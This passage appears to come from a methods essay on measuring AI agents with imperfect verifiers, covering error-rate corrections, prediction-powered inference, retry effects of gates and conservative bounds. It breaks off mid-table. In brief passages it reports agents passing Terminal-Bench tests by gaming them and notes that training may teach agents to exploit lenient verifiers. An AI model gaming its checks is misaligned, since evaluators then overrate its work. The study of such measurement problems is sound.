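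Measuring a gate's effect on violations also requires a checker that is independent of the gate. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) added a rule-based gate to τ²-bench's airline tasks, then checked the transcripts of 100 gated episodes against the same rules and found no executed violations. This confirms that the gate worked as programmed, but it can't reveal violations of policies that the rules leave out. *NOMOS* (2026), which compiles written policies into gates, used a judging model to look for such violations. The model flagged 14 database changes that the rule checker had passed.

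### How a retry can hide a gate's mistakes

False flags always lower the enforced score when the runs stay the same. With a gate, they may not lower it, because a rejection often gives the agent another attempt, which may be better than the first.

Suppose an agent never breaks the rule and would succeed in 60 of 100 runs without a gate. A faulty gate rejects 30 of its drafts at random, 18 of them correct and 12 incorrect. All 30 rejections are mistakes, because every draft kept the rule. If each rejection ends the run, the score falls to 42. If the agent may redraft instead, the score depends on how good the new drafts are.

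| What happens after the 30 false flags | Successes from the other 70 runs | Successes from the 30 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The run ends | 42 | 0 | 42 |
| One redraft, right 60% of the time | 42 | 18 | 60 |
| One redraft, right 70% of the time | 42 | 21 | 63 |

The gate accepts every redraft. In the last row, the score is 3 points higher with enforcement only because the agent revisited 30 tasks, and the rule itself contributed nothing.

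The gain can be larger if the gate tends to reject bad work for irrelevant reasons, such as untidy formatting. If 20 of the 30 rejected drafts were wrong and 10 were right, redrafting at the original 60% success rate would raise the score to 68. The gate would act as a rough quality filter even though every rejection misapplied the rule.

Retries don't help when the gate repeats its mistake, as it did in the retail episode with the pending order. The score after enforcement depends on whether false flags recur on the same tasks, how many retries the agent gets, and how much it improves with each one. If the score doesn't change, gains from retries may have offset losses from recurring false flags.

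Comparing a gated agent with an ungated one can't separate these effects, even in an otherwise careful experiment. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) ran gated and ungated agents on the same 50 airline tasks, five times each, and compared its GPT-5.2 results with an ungated score of 61.2% from the same setup rather than with a public leaderboard. This controls for the tasks, the simulated customer and the surrounding software, but not for any extra attempts that a gate allows.

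The missing comparison is an arm with equal retries but no rule. The system interrupts the agent as often as the real gate does, and at similar points in the work, but it chooses which drafts to send back without checking them against the rule. It sends each one back with a neutral request to reconsider and allows the same number of redrafts.

| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
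| Retries without the rule, minus no gate | The benefit of extra attempts |
| Gate with retries, minus retries without the rule | The effect of the rule, including the gate's errors and its specific feedback |
| Gate with retries, minus no gate | Both effects together |

In the example with redrafts that succeed 70% of the time, the agent would also score 63 in the retry-only arm. The second comparison would correctly estimate the rule's effect as zero, while the third would estimate it as 3 points.

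Im's four conditions come close to this design. The verification condition only records the checker's objections, so it provides the verdicts needed for re-scoring without affecting the agent's work. The correction condition adds redrafts together with the policy objection. Since no condition offers redrafts without the policy check, either could have caused an improvement at that step. The lack of a significant change under the strictest condition is just as hard to interpret, because redrafts may have recovered some of the successes lost to false flags.

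## Can the error rates be measured and the bias removed?

An auditor who knows *a* and *r* for the runs behind a score can solve the bias formula for the true success rate. Measuring *a* and *r* requires a calibration sample, a set of runs that each have both a verdict from the verifier and a trusted label, usually from careful human review.

Suppose an agent with a true success rate of 60% makes 1,000 runs on the invented benchmark, and an auditor reviews 200 of them, chosen at random. The verifier passed 96 of these 200 runs (48%) and 424 of the other 800 (53%).

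| Labelled runs | Verifier passed | Verifier failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, by the trusted label | 88 | 26 | 114 |
| Wrong, by the trusted label | 8 | 78 | 86 |
| Total | 96 | 104 | 200 |

The verifier rejected 26 of the 114 correct runs and accepted 8 of the 86 wrong ones, so the auditor estimates *r* at 22.8% and *a* at 9.3%.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Subtracting *a* from both sides of *m* = *a* + *J*θ and dividing by *J* gives the true success rate:

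θ = (*m* − *a*)/(1 − *a* − *r*)

For the 800 unlabelled runs, the formula gives (0.53 − 0.093)/(1 − 0.093 − 0.228), or 64.4%. It is named after Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen. Their 1978 paper, *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and provided the adjustment.

The correction removes bias but adds noise, because dividing by *J* magnifies every error in the inputs. If *m* is one point too high by chance, the estimate moves by 1/*J* points. A one-point error in *a* moves it by (1 − θ)/*J* points, and a one-point error in *r* by θ/*J*. Variance is the average squared error, so all three contributions are divided by *J*²:

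variance ≈ [*m*(1 − *m*)/*N* + θ²*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*₁ + (1 − θ)²*a*(1 − *a*)/*n*₀] / *J*²

Here *N* is the number of unlabelled runs, and *n*₁ and *n*₀ are the numbers of labelled runs that were truly correct and truly wrong. Halving *J* quadruples the variance if the numerator stays the same. In the example, the 95% margin of error is ±9.5 points. More unlabelled runs would shrink only the first term, so a small calibration sample limits the precision no matter how many times the agent runs.

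*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example of how a small calibration sample can leave a corrected rate very uncertain. Of 225 pregnant participants in an East African survey, 12 (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The correction lowers this to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 points, so the data are compatible with anything from no infections to about 10%. Roughly four fifths of the variance comes from uncertainty in the test's false positive rate, which researchers had measured on only 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive. The same problem arises for an agent with a low score, so its auditor needs many wrong runs in the calibration sample to measure the verifier's false positive rate precisely.

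### When the labels do better alone

The auditor could also ignore the verifier. Of the 200 labelled runs, 114 were correct, which gives 57% with a margin of error of 6.9 points. This estimate is more precise than the corrected score, even though it uses only the labels.

Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction is the better use of a fixed number of labels. If *a* and *r* are equal, *J* must exceed about 0.71, so both error rates must be below about 15%, even with unlimited free verdicts. None of the seven judging models they tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, met the condition at any success rate. GPT-4.1 mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

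*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison on exam questions, with one model answering and another judging. Judging plus correction needed fewer human labels than direct review for only 6 of 56 pairs of models on MMLU-Pro, and for none on MMMU-Pro, which includes images. The comparison favours judging, because it assumes unlimited verdicts and leaves out the work of finding enough correct and wrong answers to label.

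Accuracy was again a poor guide to a judge's usefulness. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but calibrating it as a judge would take about four times as many labels as reviewing the answers directly. GPT-5.5 answered 80.5% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would be nearly as accurate as Claude Sonnet 5.

### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan–Gladen correction uses the labels only to estimate error rates. It throws away their direct evidence about how often the agent succeeds. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) starts from that evidence and uses the verifier to adjust for an unrepresentative sample:

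1. Average the trusted labels. In the example, this gives 57%.
2. Compare the verifier's pass rates on the labelled and unlabelled runs. They are 48% and 53%, so the labelled runs were probably a little worse than the rest.
3. Move the average by some fraction, λ, of the difference.

As a formula:

estimate = label average + λ × (pass rate on unlabelled runs − pass rate on labelled runs)

A verifier that is too strict lowers both pass rates by the same amount on average, so its bias cancels, provided the auditor chose the labelled runs at random. The original PPI sets λ to 1. A refinement called PPI++ picks the λ that minimises the variance, which is 0.53 here, so the estimate rises by 2.7 points to 59.7%.

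| Method | Estimate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's score on the unlabelled runs | 53.0% | ±3.5 points |
| Trusted labels alone | 57.0% | ±6.9 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 64.4% | ±9.5 points |
| PPI, with λ = 1 | 62.0% | ±6.6 points |
| PPI++ | 59.7% | ±5.4 points |

The raw score has the smallest margin of error, but its interval excludes the true rate of 60%. One invented sample can't show which method comes closest on average, so the margins are more informative than the estimates.

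*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proved that the order of the last three rows holds generally. With large samples and a verifier that is better than chance but imperfect, PPI is always more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction. PPI++ is as precise as any method can be with pass-or-fail verdicts and no other information about the runs. In simulations with a judge that was right 60% of the time, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

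Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on human votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models, using a tenth of the votes as labels. The 90% intervals for Claude's win rate were 76 to 96 points wide with the Rogan–Gladen correction and 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++. The 41 to 49 human labels alone would give intervals about 25 points wide, so the judges seem to have added almost no precision.

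Theory predicts this for such weak judges, whose *J* ranged from 0.14 to 0.46. When the score and the true success rate are both near 50%, unlimited verdicts can reduce the variance of the label average by a fraction of about *J*². That reduction is 2% when *J* is 0.14. When *J* is 0.7 it is nearly half, so an auditor could get the same precision from about half as many labels.

### Combining an audit of passes with an audit of failures

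Audits of real benchmarks often re-examine only failures, which gives *f*, the share overturned, or only passes, which gives the corresponding share, *g*. The true success rate needs both:

θ = *m*(1 − *g*) + (1 − *m*)*f*

The first term is the estimated share of runs that the verifier correctly passed, and the second is the estimated share that it wrongly failed. In the calibration sample, 8 of 96 passes were wrong, so *g* is 8.3%, and 26 of 104 failures were correct runs, so *f* is 25%. The verifier passed 52% of all 1,000 runs, so the estimated success rate is 47.7% + 12% = 59.7%. This matches the PPI++ estimate exactly, because Chen and colleagues' most precise estimator reduces to this formula when verdicts are pass-or-fail.

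With only one of the audits, the other group of runs could contain anything from no successes to nothing else:

| Runs audited | What the audit finds | Possible true success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Failures only | False rejections, 12% of all runs | 12% to 64% |
| Passes only | False acceptances, 4.3% of all runs | 47.7% to 95.7% |
| Both | Both errors | 59.7%, give or take sampling error |

One audit isn't enough to calculate *r* or *a* either, because both have denominators that depend on θ. The false rejection rate *r* is (1 − *m*)*f*/θ, or 20.1% here, and *a* is *mg*/(1 − θ), or 10.7%.

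The auditor has to weight the passes and failures by their shares of all runs. Suppose reviewers label 100 passes and 100 failures from an agent that scores 10%, and find the same *g* and *f* as before. A plain average of their labels gives 58%, but the weighted average is 32% because 90% of the agent's runs were failures.

Sampling each group in proportion to its size is a good default. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers by the model's stated confidence and simulated audits with 200 labels. The typical error was 2.5 points when they sampled in proportion to group size and 4.6 points when they took equal numbers from each group. Taking equal numbers was worse than using a simple random sample with no grouping, which would have an error of about 2.8 points.

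When a judge gives a score instead of a pass or fail, the auditor can form more than two groups. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) divided model outputs into ten groups by score, sampled from each in proportion to its size, and took the weighted average of the human labels. In their main tests, adding the best fixed PPI-type correction reduced the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5%, because the grouping had already captured most of the useful information in the scores.

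Labelling more outputs where the labels vary most can reduce the variance further, but it is riskier. In the running example, the ideal split would be 82 passes and 118 failures, which lowers the variance from labelling by only 5%. Liu and colleagues found that unequal sampling sometimes increased the error, because judges were confident about outputs on which people's verdicts varied a lot.

All of this requires selecting runs at random within each group, because reviewers who pick runs that look suspicious will overstate *f* or *g*. Since verifier errors tend to cluster by task, the margin of error should account for the number of tasks as well as the number of labels.

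### Error rates borrowed from another agent

Human labels are expensive, so calibrating a verifier once and reusing the rates would save money. The Rogan–Gladen correction allows this in principle. Lee and colleagues showed that it stays unbiased when the calibration runs come from an agent with a different success rate, provided that *a* and *r* are the same for both agents. PPI doesn't stay unbiased in this case, because *f* and *g* change with the success rate even when the verifier's error rates don't.

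But *a* and *r* often differ between agents too. Judged by the strengthened tests for SWE-bench Verified, the original tests accepted 39% of Claude 4.5 Opus's wrong patches and 2.5% of Llama 4 Scout's. Assuming no false rejections, correcting Claude's 74.4% score with Llama's rate gives 73.7%, but Claude scored 58.0% on the strengthened tests. Correcting Llama's 8.0% score with Claude's rate gives −51%.

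Edwards and colleagues explain that an estimate below 0% or above 100% means that, apart from sampling noise, the assumed error rates could not have produced the observed score at any true rate. But an estimate within the possible range, such as Claude's 73.7%, is no evidence that the borrowed rates were right.

Comparisons between agents are even more fragile. When the verifier's error rates are the same for both agents, the corrected gap is the measured gap divided by *J*. If *J* is positive, this division can't change which agent is ahead. When the raw scores put the agents in the wrong order, the correction therefore preserves that order and magnifies the gap.

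This happened on the biology questions in Fiedler's study, where the judge Mistral Large had ranked Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B in the wrong order. The judge's *J* was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Fiedler applied the error rates measured on Qwen to both models, as a company might when it has labels for an existing model and wants to test a new one.

| Estimate of Gemma's lead over Qwen | Points | 95% interval |
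|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with Qwen's error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with each model's own rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ with each model's own labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Correcting with the borrowed rates put Gemma's accuracy at 24%, when it was 77%. Using each model's own rates removed the false confidence, but Gemma's *J* was so close to zero that the interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++ ranked the models correctly with the same total number of labels as the correction with borrowed rates, though it overstated the lead. All the labels came from one random third of the 717 questions, so an unlucky draw may explain the overstatement.

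In one set of Fiedler's simulations, the true gap between two models was 5 points and *J* was 0.3 for the first model. As *J* for the second model rose from 0.3 to 0.6, the shared correction became more biased, until the corrected gap was further from the true gap than the raw gap was. PPI++ with separate labels stayed fairly stable throughout.

Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each model, and the difference between the two values, before sharing a calibration. In biology, the interval for the difference excluded zero, which would have given a clear warning. The check would not have given a clear warning in mathematics, where the shared correction still turned a practical tie of +0.3 points into a significant deficit of 8.9 points. The check also requires labels for both models, so sharing saves much less labeling.

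### When the verifier flags nothing

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand. An automated gate passed or failed each simulated conversation. In one batch, the gate passed all 100 conversations, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them.

The Rogan–Gladen formula cannot correct this score, whatever the error rates. When *m* is 100%, the formula becomes (1 − *a*)/(1 − *a* − *r*). For any verifier better than chance, this is 100% if *r* is zero and more than 100% otherwise. If the gate passes everything, *a* is 100% and *r* is zero, so the formula divides zero by zero.

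This happened mostly because the gate didn't use the quality scores that a language model gave each conversation. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a hard-coded check. In a set of 220 conversations, the judging model noted a suspected bug in 125, but the gate passed all 220. The study is therefore weak evidence that judging models can't detect such defects, though it does show that a team can think it is checking quality when it is only checking for crashes.

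The 23 defects also can't be turned into a failure rate, because one conversation may contain several distinct faults and one fault may recur in many conversations. To estimate the true success rate, reviewers would have to mark each conversation in a random sample as acceptable or not. PPI and the combined audit would then still work. Every run is a recorded pass, so θ is 1 − *g*, and the estimate depends only on the human labels.

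### Errors in the trusted labels

If the trusted labels are wrong, PPI and the combined audit estimate how many runs the labellers would have passed, which may differ from how many were correct.

In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) checked some of the human labels on AgentRewardBench's 1,302 web-agent runs. An expert re-examined 30 runs that had ended within the step limit and that the original annotators had marked as successful. The expert judged 8 to be failures. In one of these, the agent was asked to find the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it chose one with a phone screenshot.

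The paper reports 8 of 30, or 27%, as a false positive rate, but all 30 were runs that human annotators had passed. The 27% is therefore the annotators' *g*, the share of passed runs that were wrong. Their false acceptance rate *a*, the share of wrong runs that they passed, could be much lower. For instance, if they passed 30 of every 100 runs, 8 of them wrongly, and were right about the 70 they failed, there would be 78 wrong runs and *a* would be 8/78, or about 10%. The expert reviewed only runs that the annotators had passed, so the check can't detect correct runs that they rejected.

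The sample is small, with a 95% interval of 14% to 44%, and one person judged it by Rosset and colleagues' own definition of success. Still, AgentRewardBench's annotators had agreed 89% of the time, so high agreement evidently doesn't guarantee labels that another reviewer would accept, since two people can overlook the same detail.

Human reviewers also miss defects. Zhang and colleagues had two annotators independently review 80 conversations. One flagged 15 as defective and the other flagged 9, with 8 in common. In seven of the eight disagreements, one annotator found a real defect that the other missed. Labels from a single reviewer would probably make this agent look better than it is.

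Showing reviewers the verifier's verdict may help them find such defects, but it makes the labels less independent. Rosset and colleagues had annotators judge 106 runs, then showed them their verifier's verdict and reasoning. The annotators changed 16.6% of their judgments about success, nearly always from success to failure. Some of these changes were clearly right. One annotator had accepted an agent's pick for the cheapest used Porsche until the verifier's reasoning identified a cheaper one in the same search results. But the revisions also lowered the verifier's measured false rejection rate from 62% to 35%, although the verifier hadn't changed. An auditor who wants to measure a verifier's errors should collect the labels before anyone sees its verdicts, and keep any later revisions separate.

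Errors in the labels can affect the score more than the verifier errors they are meant to correct. If 8 in 30 of the runs labelled correct in the running example were actually wrong, and no other runs were mislabelled, the label average would fall from 57% to 42%. The auditor can treat the first round of labels as another imperfect verifier. A more careful reviewer then rechecks random samples of the runs labelled correct and the runs labelled incorrect, and the auditor combines the two results with the same formula.

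## When is a reported effect a conservative bound?

A reported effect is a conservative bound if the true effect is at least as large. Evaluators who can show this can defend a result without knowing the verifier's exact error rates. A strict verifier's mistakes all count against the agent, but they can understate one effect and exaggerate another, so strictness alone does not make a reported effect conservative.

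The table applies to verifiers that make only one kind of error. For a rule checker, a false rejection means flagging a run that kept the rule, and a false acceptance means missing a violation.

| Claim | Only false rejections | Only false acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| "The agent solves at least X% of tasks" | Conservative: every recorded pass is a real success. | Inflated: some recorded passes are failures. |
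| "Method B beats A by at least X points", with equal error rates | Conservative: the gap shrinks by the factor 1 − *r*. | Conservative: the gap shrinks by the factor 1 − *a*. |
| The same claim, with error rates that may differ | Undetermined: A may lose more correct runs than B. | Undetermined: B may gain more false passes than A. |
| "At least X% of runs break the rule" | Inflated: some flagged runs kept the rule. | Conservative: every flagged run is a real violation. |
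| "The rule costs at least X points", with errors in the rule checker | Inflated: false flags remove successes that kept the rule. | Conservative: some successes that broke the rule still count. |
| The same claim, with errors in the task verifier | Conservative: enforcement can't remove a success that the verifier never recorded. | Inflated: enforcement may also remove passes that were never successes. |
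| The same claim, with a gate that blocks actions during the run | Undetermined: a wrongly blocked agent may fail, or may do better on a retry. | Undetermined: blocking the violation might have led to success or failure. |

If the verifier makes both kinds of error, only the row with equal error rates keeps a known direction, provided that *J* is positive.

In the earlier enforcement example, five false flags lowered the enforced score from 45% to 40%, so the claim that "the agent succeeds within the rules at least 40% of the time" is conservative. But the same five errors made the rule appear to lower the agent's score more than it did.

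### When false rejections leave a gain conservative

Suppose a verifier never accepts a wrong run, and an evaluator uses it to compare a baseline (arm 1) with a new method (arm 2). Let *L* be the share of all an arm's runs that the verifier wrongly rejects, which equals θ*r*. Each measured score is θ − *L*, so the measured gain is:

*m*₂ − *m*₁ = (θ₂ − θ₁) − (*L*₂ − *L*₁)

The measured gain is no larger than the true gain exactly when *L*₂ ≥ *L*₁, that is, when the better arm loses at least as large a share of its runs as the baseline does.

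Equal false rejection rates guarantee this, because the arm with more correct runs loses more of them. In the earlier example, with true success rates of 40% and 60% and *r* at 20%, the baseline loses 8 points and the new method loses 12. The rates don't have to be exactly equal. In this example, the measured gain would exceed the true gain only if the baseline's rate were more than one and a half times the new method's.

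An audit of recorded failures can make verifier errors look equal across arms when they are not. If reviewers overturn the same share of failures in both arms, the baseline has lost more runs to these errors because it has more failures. With scores of 32% and 48%, overturning 10% of failures adds 6.8 points to the baseline and 5.2 to the new method, reducing the gain from 16 points to 14.4. If reviewers overturn 10% of the baseline's failures, the measured gain is conservative only if they overturn at least 13.1% of the new method's.

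In the WebArena-Lite audit by Gan and colleagues, verifier errors overstated the benefit of a written guide at one step limit and understated it at another. With 25 steps allowed, the guide raised GPT-5.5's recorded passes from 43 to 51 of 165 tasks, a gain of 4.8 points. Reviewers then overturned 14 failures without the guide and 12 with it, which cut the gain to 3.6 points. With 15 steps, they overturned more failures with the guide than without it, which raised the gain from zero to 1.8 points. These shifts amount to only two or three tasks and may be chance.

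The inflation can be much larger when the baseline presents its answers in an unusual format. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) compared the base model Qwen2.5-7B with a version trained further on mathematics problems, using 500 multiple-choice questions from the ARC-Challenge benchmark. One common type of answer extractor reads only what a model puts inside a box, a formatting command used in mathematics. The trained model used the box more often, while the base model tended to state its answer in a sentence. Training raised measured accuracy by 30.6 points with the box-only extractor, but by 9.8 points with an extractor that also read answers in the text of the same outputs.

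The box-only extractor errs mainly by rejecting correct answers, so each model's score is roughly a lower bound on its accuracy. But the reported gain from training is three times too large, because the extractor lowered the base model's score by 20.8 points more than the trained model's.

Lyu pooled the clear gains of four pairs of models on three benchmarks and attributed 82% of the total to format. The share was 77% when independent model readers replaced Lyu's extractor. Some prompts asked for a boxed answer, so failing an unboxed one was arguably correct, but the share was even higher (86%) with a prompt that added no such request. On a larger pair of models with a different training recipe, almost none of the gain came from format, so the type of extractor alone doesn't determine how large the problem is.

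Unequal losses can also arise between unrelated models. *ABCD* (2026) used a pattern modelled on the one in the MMLU-Pro exam's own evaluation code. It matched over 95% of most models' outputs, but only about 70% to 80% for two DeepSeek models. Suppose two models both answer 80% of questions correctly, and a pattern reads 95% of one model's answers and 75% of the other's. If unread answers count as wrong, the models score 76% and 60%. (*ABCD* avoids most of this by trying other patterns when the first fails.)

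Simulations in *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* also show that the direction of the bias depends on which group has a larger share of its cases missed. When tests with no false positives missed 7.5% of infections among the vaccinated and 2.5% among the unvaccinated, the vaccine looked slightly more effective than it was. Swapping the two rates made it look less effective.

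### What else has to hold

A conservative claim about a gain also depends on five other conditions:

1. The verifier's errors really do go one way.
2. Ungraded runs don't favour either arm.
3. The agent doesn't exploit the verifier.
4. Correcting a verifier error never lowers a score.
5. The evaluator reports sampling error separately.

A long record of false rejections doesn't rule out false acceptances. Very few of the verifier defects in ReviveBench let wrong work pass, but one that did, in the fluid-dynamics task, forced Liu and colleagues to retract a conclusion. An earlier version of the paper had argued that models must have written genuine solvers because they passed exact checks.

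A verifier can be too lenient even when scores are low. Frontier agents score below 1% on the hardest tier of the benchmark Agents' Last Exam. But of the 158 findings from an audit of its verifiers, *Veritas* (2026) counts 91 that make a verifier too lenient and 29 that make it too strict. One verifier for a genetics task didn't penalize wrong genes, so an agent could list any number of them.

A single score is a conservative bound if false rejections clearly outnumber false acceptances. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use live software tools, describes the disagreement between its verifier and human reviewers as one-sided. The reviewers checked 750 results from one model and agreed with the verifier on 74% of them, including about 95% of its passes. If the reviewers were right, false acceptances made up at most about 5% of all runs, and the remaining disagreements,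 at least 21% of runs, were false rejections. The model's score would then be at least 16 points too low. Bounding a comparison with another model would require the same figures for that model.

Applying the same rule to ungraded runs in both arms doesn't make a comparison fair if one arm has many more of them. HAL counted ungraded runs as failures for both of its scaffolds, which made the Generalist's scores lower bounds but inflated Tool-Calling's lead. Excluding runs can also distort a comparison. In ReviveBench, 37 of 215 runs ended in gateway or quota errors, and 13 of another 33 runs, by GLM-5.3 flash, ended in infrastructure failures. Liu and colleagues exclude these runs but report how many there were, so readers can calculate what the scores would be if all of them had failed or all had succeeded.

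To keep a claimed gain conservative, an evaluator can count the new method's ungraded runs as failures and the baseline's as passes. If each has 100 runs, and the new method passes 60 with 5 ungraded while the baseline passes 50 with 3 ungraded, the conservative estimate of the gain is 60 − 53 = 7 points instead of 10.

An agent that exploits the verifier creates false acceptances that earlier tests of the verifier may not have revealed. When Dong, Zhan and Hu reran 13 Terminal-Bench tasks, two of GPT-5.3 Codex's 39 runs passed by gaming the tests, which added 5 points to its score. If a new training method teaches an agent to game tests, the false passes will appear mostly in the better arm and inflate its measured gain.

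Stronger agents can also gain more from a lenient verifier without trying to. In a follow-up experiment in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, three model judges reviewed patches from eight configurations of the coding agent OpenHands. The judges tended to accept more of the failed patches from more capable configurations, with an average rank correlation of 0.94.

The fourth condition checks the first. If a verifier makes only false rejections, a correct repair can only turn failures into passes. In *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), a linguistics contest for AI systems, better answer parsing never lowered a score. It raised Claude Opus's score from 61.0 to 75.1 and left runs with clean formatting unchanged. The original scores were conservative with respect to parsing errors, but a comparison between Claude Opus and a cleanly formatted run would have been off by 14 points.

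Fixing a verifier can reorder a leaderboard even if the fixes only raise scores. Liu regraded τ²-bench's banking runs with a later release of the benchmark's verifier and found that no pass became a failure. But 4 of the leaderboard's 136 pairs of entries swapped order, and Gemini 3 Flash moved from ninth place to a tie for fifth.

Some repairs lower scores. Correcting WebArena's reference answer from 24 orders to 21, for example, fails any agent that gave the old answer. Other repairs can raise scores whether or not the original check was wrong. Dropping a check can't lower a score, even if the check was correct. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026) raised an agent's success rate on data-transformation tasks from 22.7% to 32.5%, mostly by fixing the evaluation script but partly by dropping unreliable reference columns.

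Correcting each agent's score separately can make the gap between the scores less accurate. In *Same Executions, Different Gaps*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) used a model judge to assess attempts by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-VL-72B at the same 300 web tasks. Compared with the benchmarks' verdicts, the judge's scores were 5.8 points too low for Claude and 6.5 too low for Qwen, so Claude's lead was only 0.7 points too large. Calibrating each score separately brought both closer to the benchmarks' verdicts, but Claude's was now 5.4 points too high and Qwen's 1.5 too low, which made the lead 6.9 points too large.

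Even if a verifier shrinks gains on average, a single experiment can overstate the gain by chance. Suppose two agents have true success rates of 60% and 70%, *r* is 20% for both, and each makes 500 independent runs. The expected measured gain is 8 points, but about one experiment in four would measure more than the true 10. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* explains that a larger study reduces random error but not systematic error. A conservative claim should therefore start from the lower end of the confidence interval.

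### How to support a claim of one-sided error

An audit that finds no false acceptances doesn't show that the verifier never makes them. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. The audit therefore rules out only rates above about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. When no errors are found, the upper bound on the error rate is about 10% for 30 cases and 1% for 300.

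One error in 27 cases allows a rate of about 19%, the upper end of the exact two-sided 95% interval. (The rule of three is a one-sided limit. The equivalent limit for one error in 27 is about 16%.)

When estimating *a*, the count *n* must include only wrong runs. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time, a random sample of 100 runs contains only about 10 wrong ones, so finding no false acceptances still allows *a* to be as high as 26%. For a single score, auditing recorded passes is simpler. If 100 randomly chosen passes are all correct, at most about 3% of passes are false, and an agent that scores 60% truly succeeds at least 58.2% of the time, apart from sampling error in the score. Since errors cluster by task, several runs of one task shouldn't count as independent cases.

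Limits on *a* and *r* obtained this way can serve as the caps *A* and *R* in the earlier interval for the true success rate. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) similarly uses validated confidence limits on a model's accuracy to calculate bounds.

A clean result also depends on how well the auditor looked. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives the same warning about drug trials that detect no side effects. As a basic control, *Veritas* ran its auditing model on one verifier written to be correct and another with a planted defect. The model reported nothing on the first and found the defect in the second.

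An auditor can test a verifier for false rejections using solutions known to be correct, and separately for false acceptances using solutions known to be wrong. Each set can reveal only one kind of error. In VerifierBench, one verifier for a booking-cancellation task rejected all 20 wrong solutions. It also rejected all 7 correct ones, because it required the raw text of the agent's commands to be valid JSON.

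Yin and colleagues therefore require their test cases to expose three useless verifiers: one that accepts everything, one that rejects everything, and one that accepts only the reference solution. Exposing the third requires correct solutions that differ from the reference.

Prepared wrong solutions may not resemble the mistakes a particular agent makes, so the auditor also needs a sample of that agent's own runs. An error rate measured on one benchmark may not hold on another. *Grading the Grader* (2026) reports a false rejection rate of 1.3% on one data-analysis benchmark and warns that this rate may not apply to tasks with more complex answers.

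For a comparison, the auditor has to examine both arms, and showing that their error rates are equal can take many labels. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) studied how often models make unsupported claims about invented films, cities and scientists under pressure from a user. In an audit of 288 responses, an automatic scorer agreed with the reference labels 92% of the time, but its false positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across six prompts. The audit was too small to show that the true rates differed. Crayton estimates that detecting a 10-point difference would take, for each prompt, about 292 responses that contain no unsupported claim.

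Labelling the same 300 cases under each prompt of interest reduced the apparent effect of one kind of pressure from 9.3 points to 2.3, with an interval that included zero. The reference labels came from another language model, so they may contain errors too.

### METR's assumption about failed patches

METR compared test scores with maintainers' decisions and assumed that maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the tests. If the tests wrongly rejected some patches that maintainers would have merged, the true merge rate is higher than METR's figure and the reported gap of 24.2 points is too large. The reported gap is therefore an upper bound with respect to this error, not a conservative estimate.

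METR found a valid patch among the failed ones for 1 of 27 issues, which shows that such errors occur, but not how often. The patches came from a pilot and a secondary check, and there were too few to make separate estimates for each model.

The next table shows how the gap would change if maintainers would have merged some of the failed patches. It uses the average test score of about 58% that METR's results imply, keeps METR's 68% adjustment, and treats the share of issues as a share of patches.

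| Failed patches that maintainers would merge | Gap |
|---|---|
| None, as METR assumes | 24.2 points |
| 3.7%, as in the check | 21.9 points |
| 19%, the upper limit if the sample were random | about 12 points |
| 39% | 0 |

METR also reports that correcting for the observed rate gives similar results. The finding that test scores overstate the share of mergeable patches looks sound, because false rejections would have to be far more common than the check suggests to account for the whole gap. The size of the gap is less certain than its standard error of 2.7 points implies.

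The assumption isn't needed when comparing only patches that passed the tests. METR's averages imply that maintainers accepted about 39% of the AI patches that passed, compared with 68% of the human patches that passed. False rejections by the tests don't affect either percentage, because both exclude rejected patches.

The same assumption could bias METR's weaker finding, that merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, in either direction. If maintainers would have merged the same share of every model's failed patches, correcting the assumption would raise older models' merge rates most, and the true gap between the trends would be larger. If the tests instead rejected the same share of every model's mergeable patches, the correction would raise newer models' merge rates most, and the gap would be smaller.

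### How much differential error would erase a gain?

When evaluators can't show that error rates are equal, they can calculate how unequal the rates would have to be to erase the result. Suppose a baseline scores 50% and a new method 58%. Let each method's net error be its false acceptances minus its false rejections, as a share of all its runs. By the identity for differential error, the true gain is zero if the new method's net error is 8 points higher than the baseline's. Each row below gives one combination of error rates that would make the true gain zero.

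| Errors the verifier makes | Rate for the baseline | Rate for the new method |
|---|---|---|
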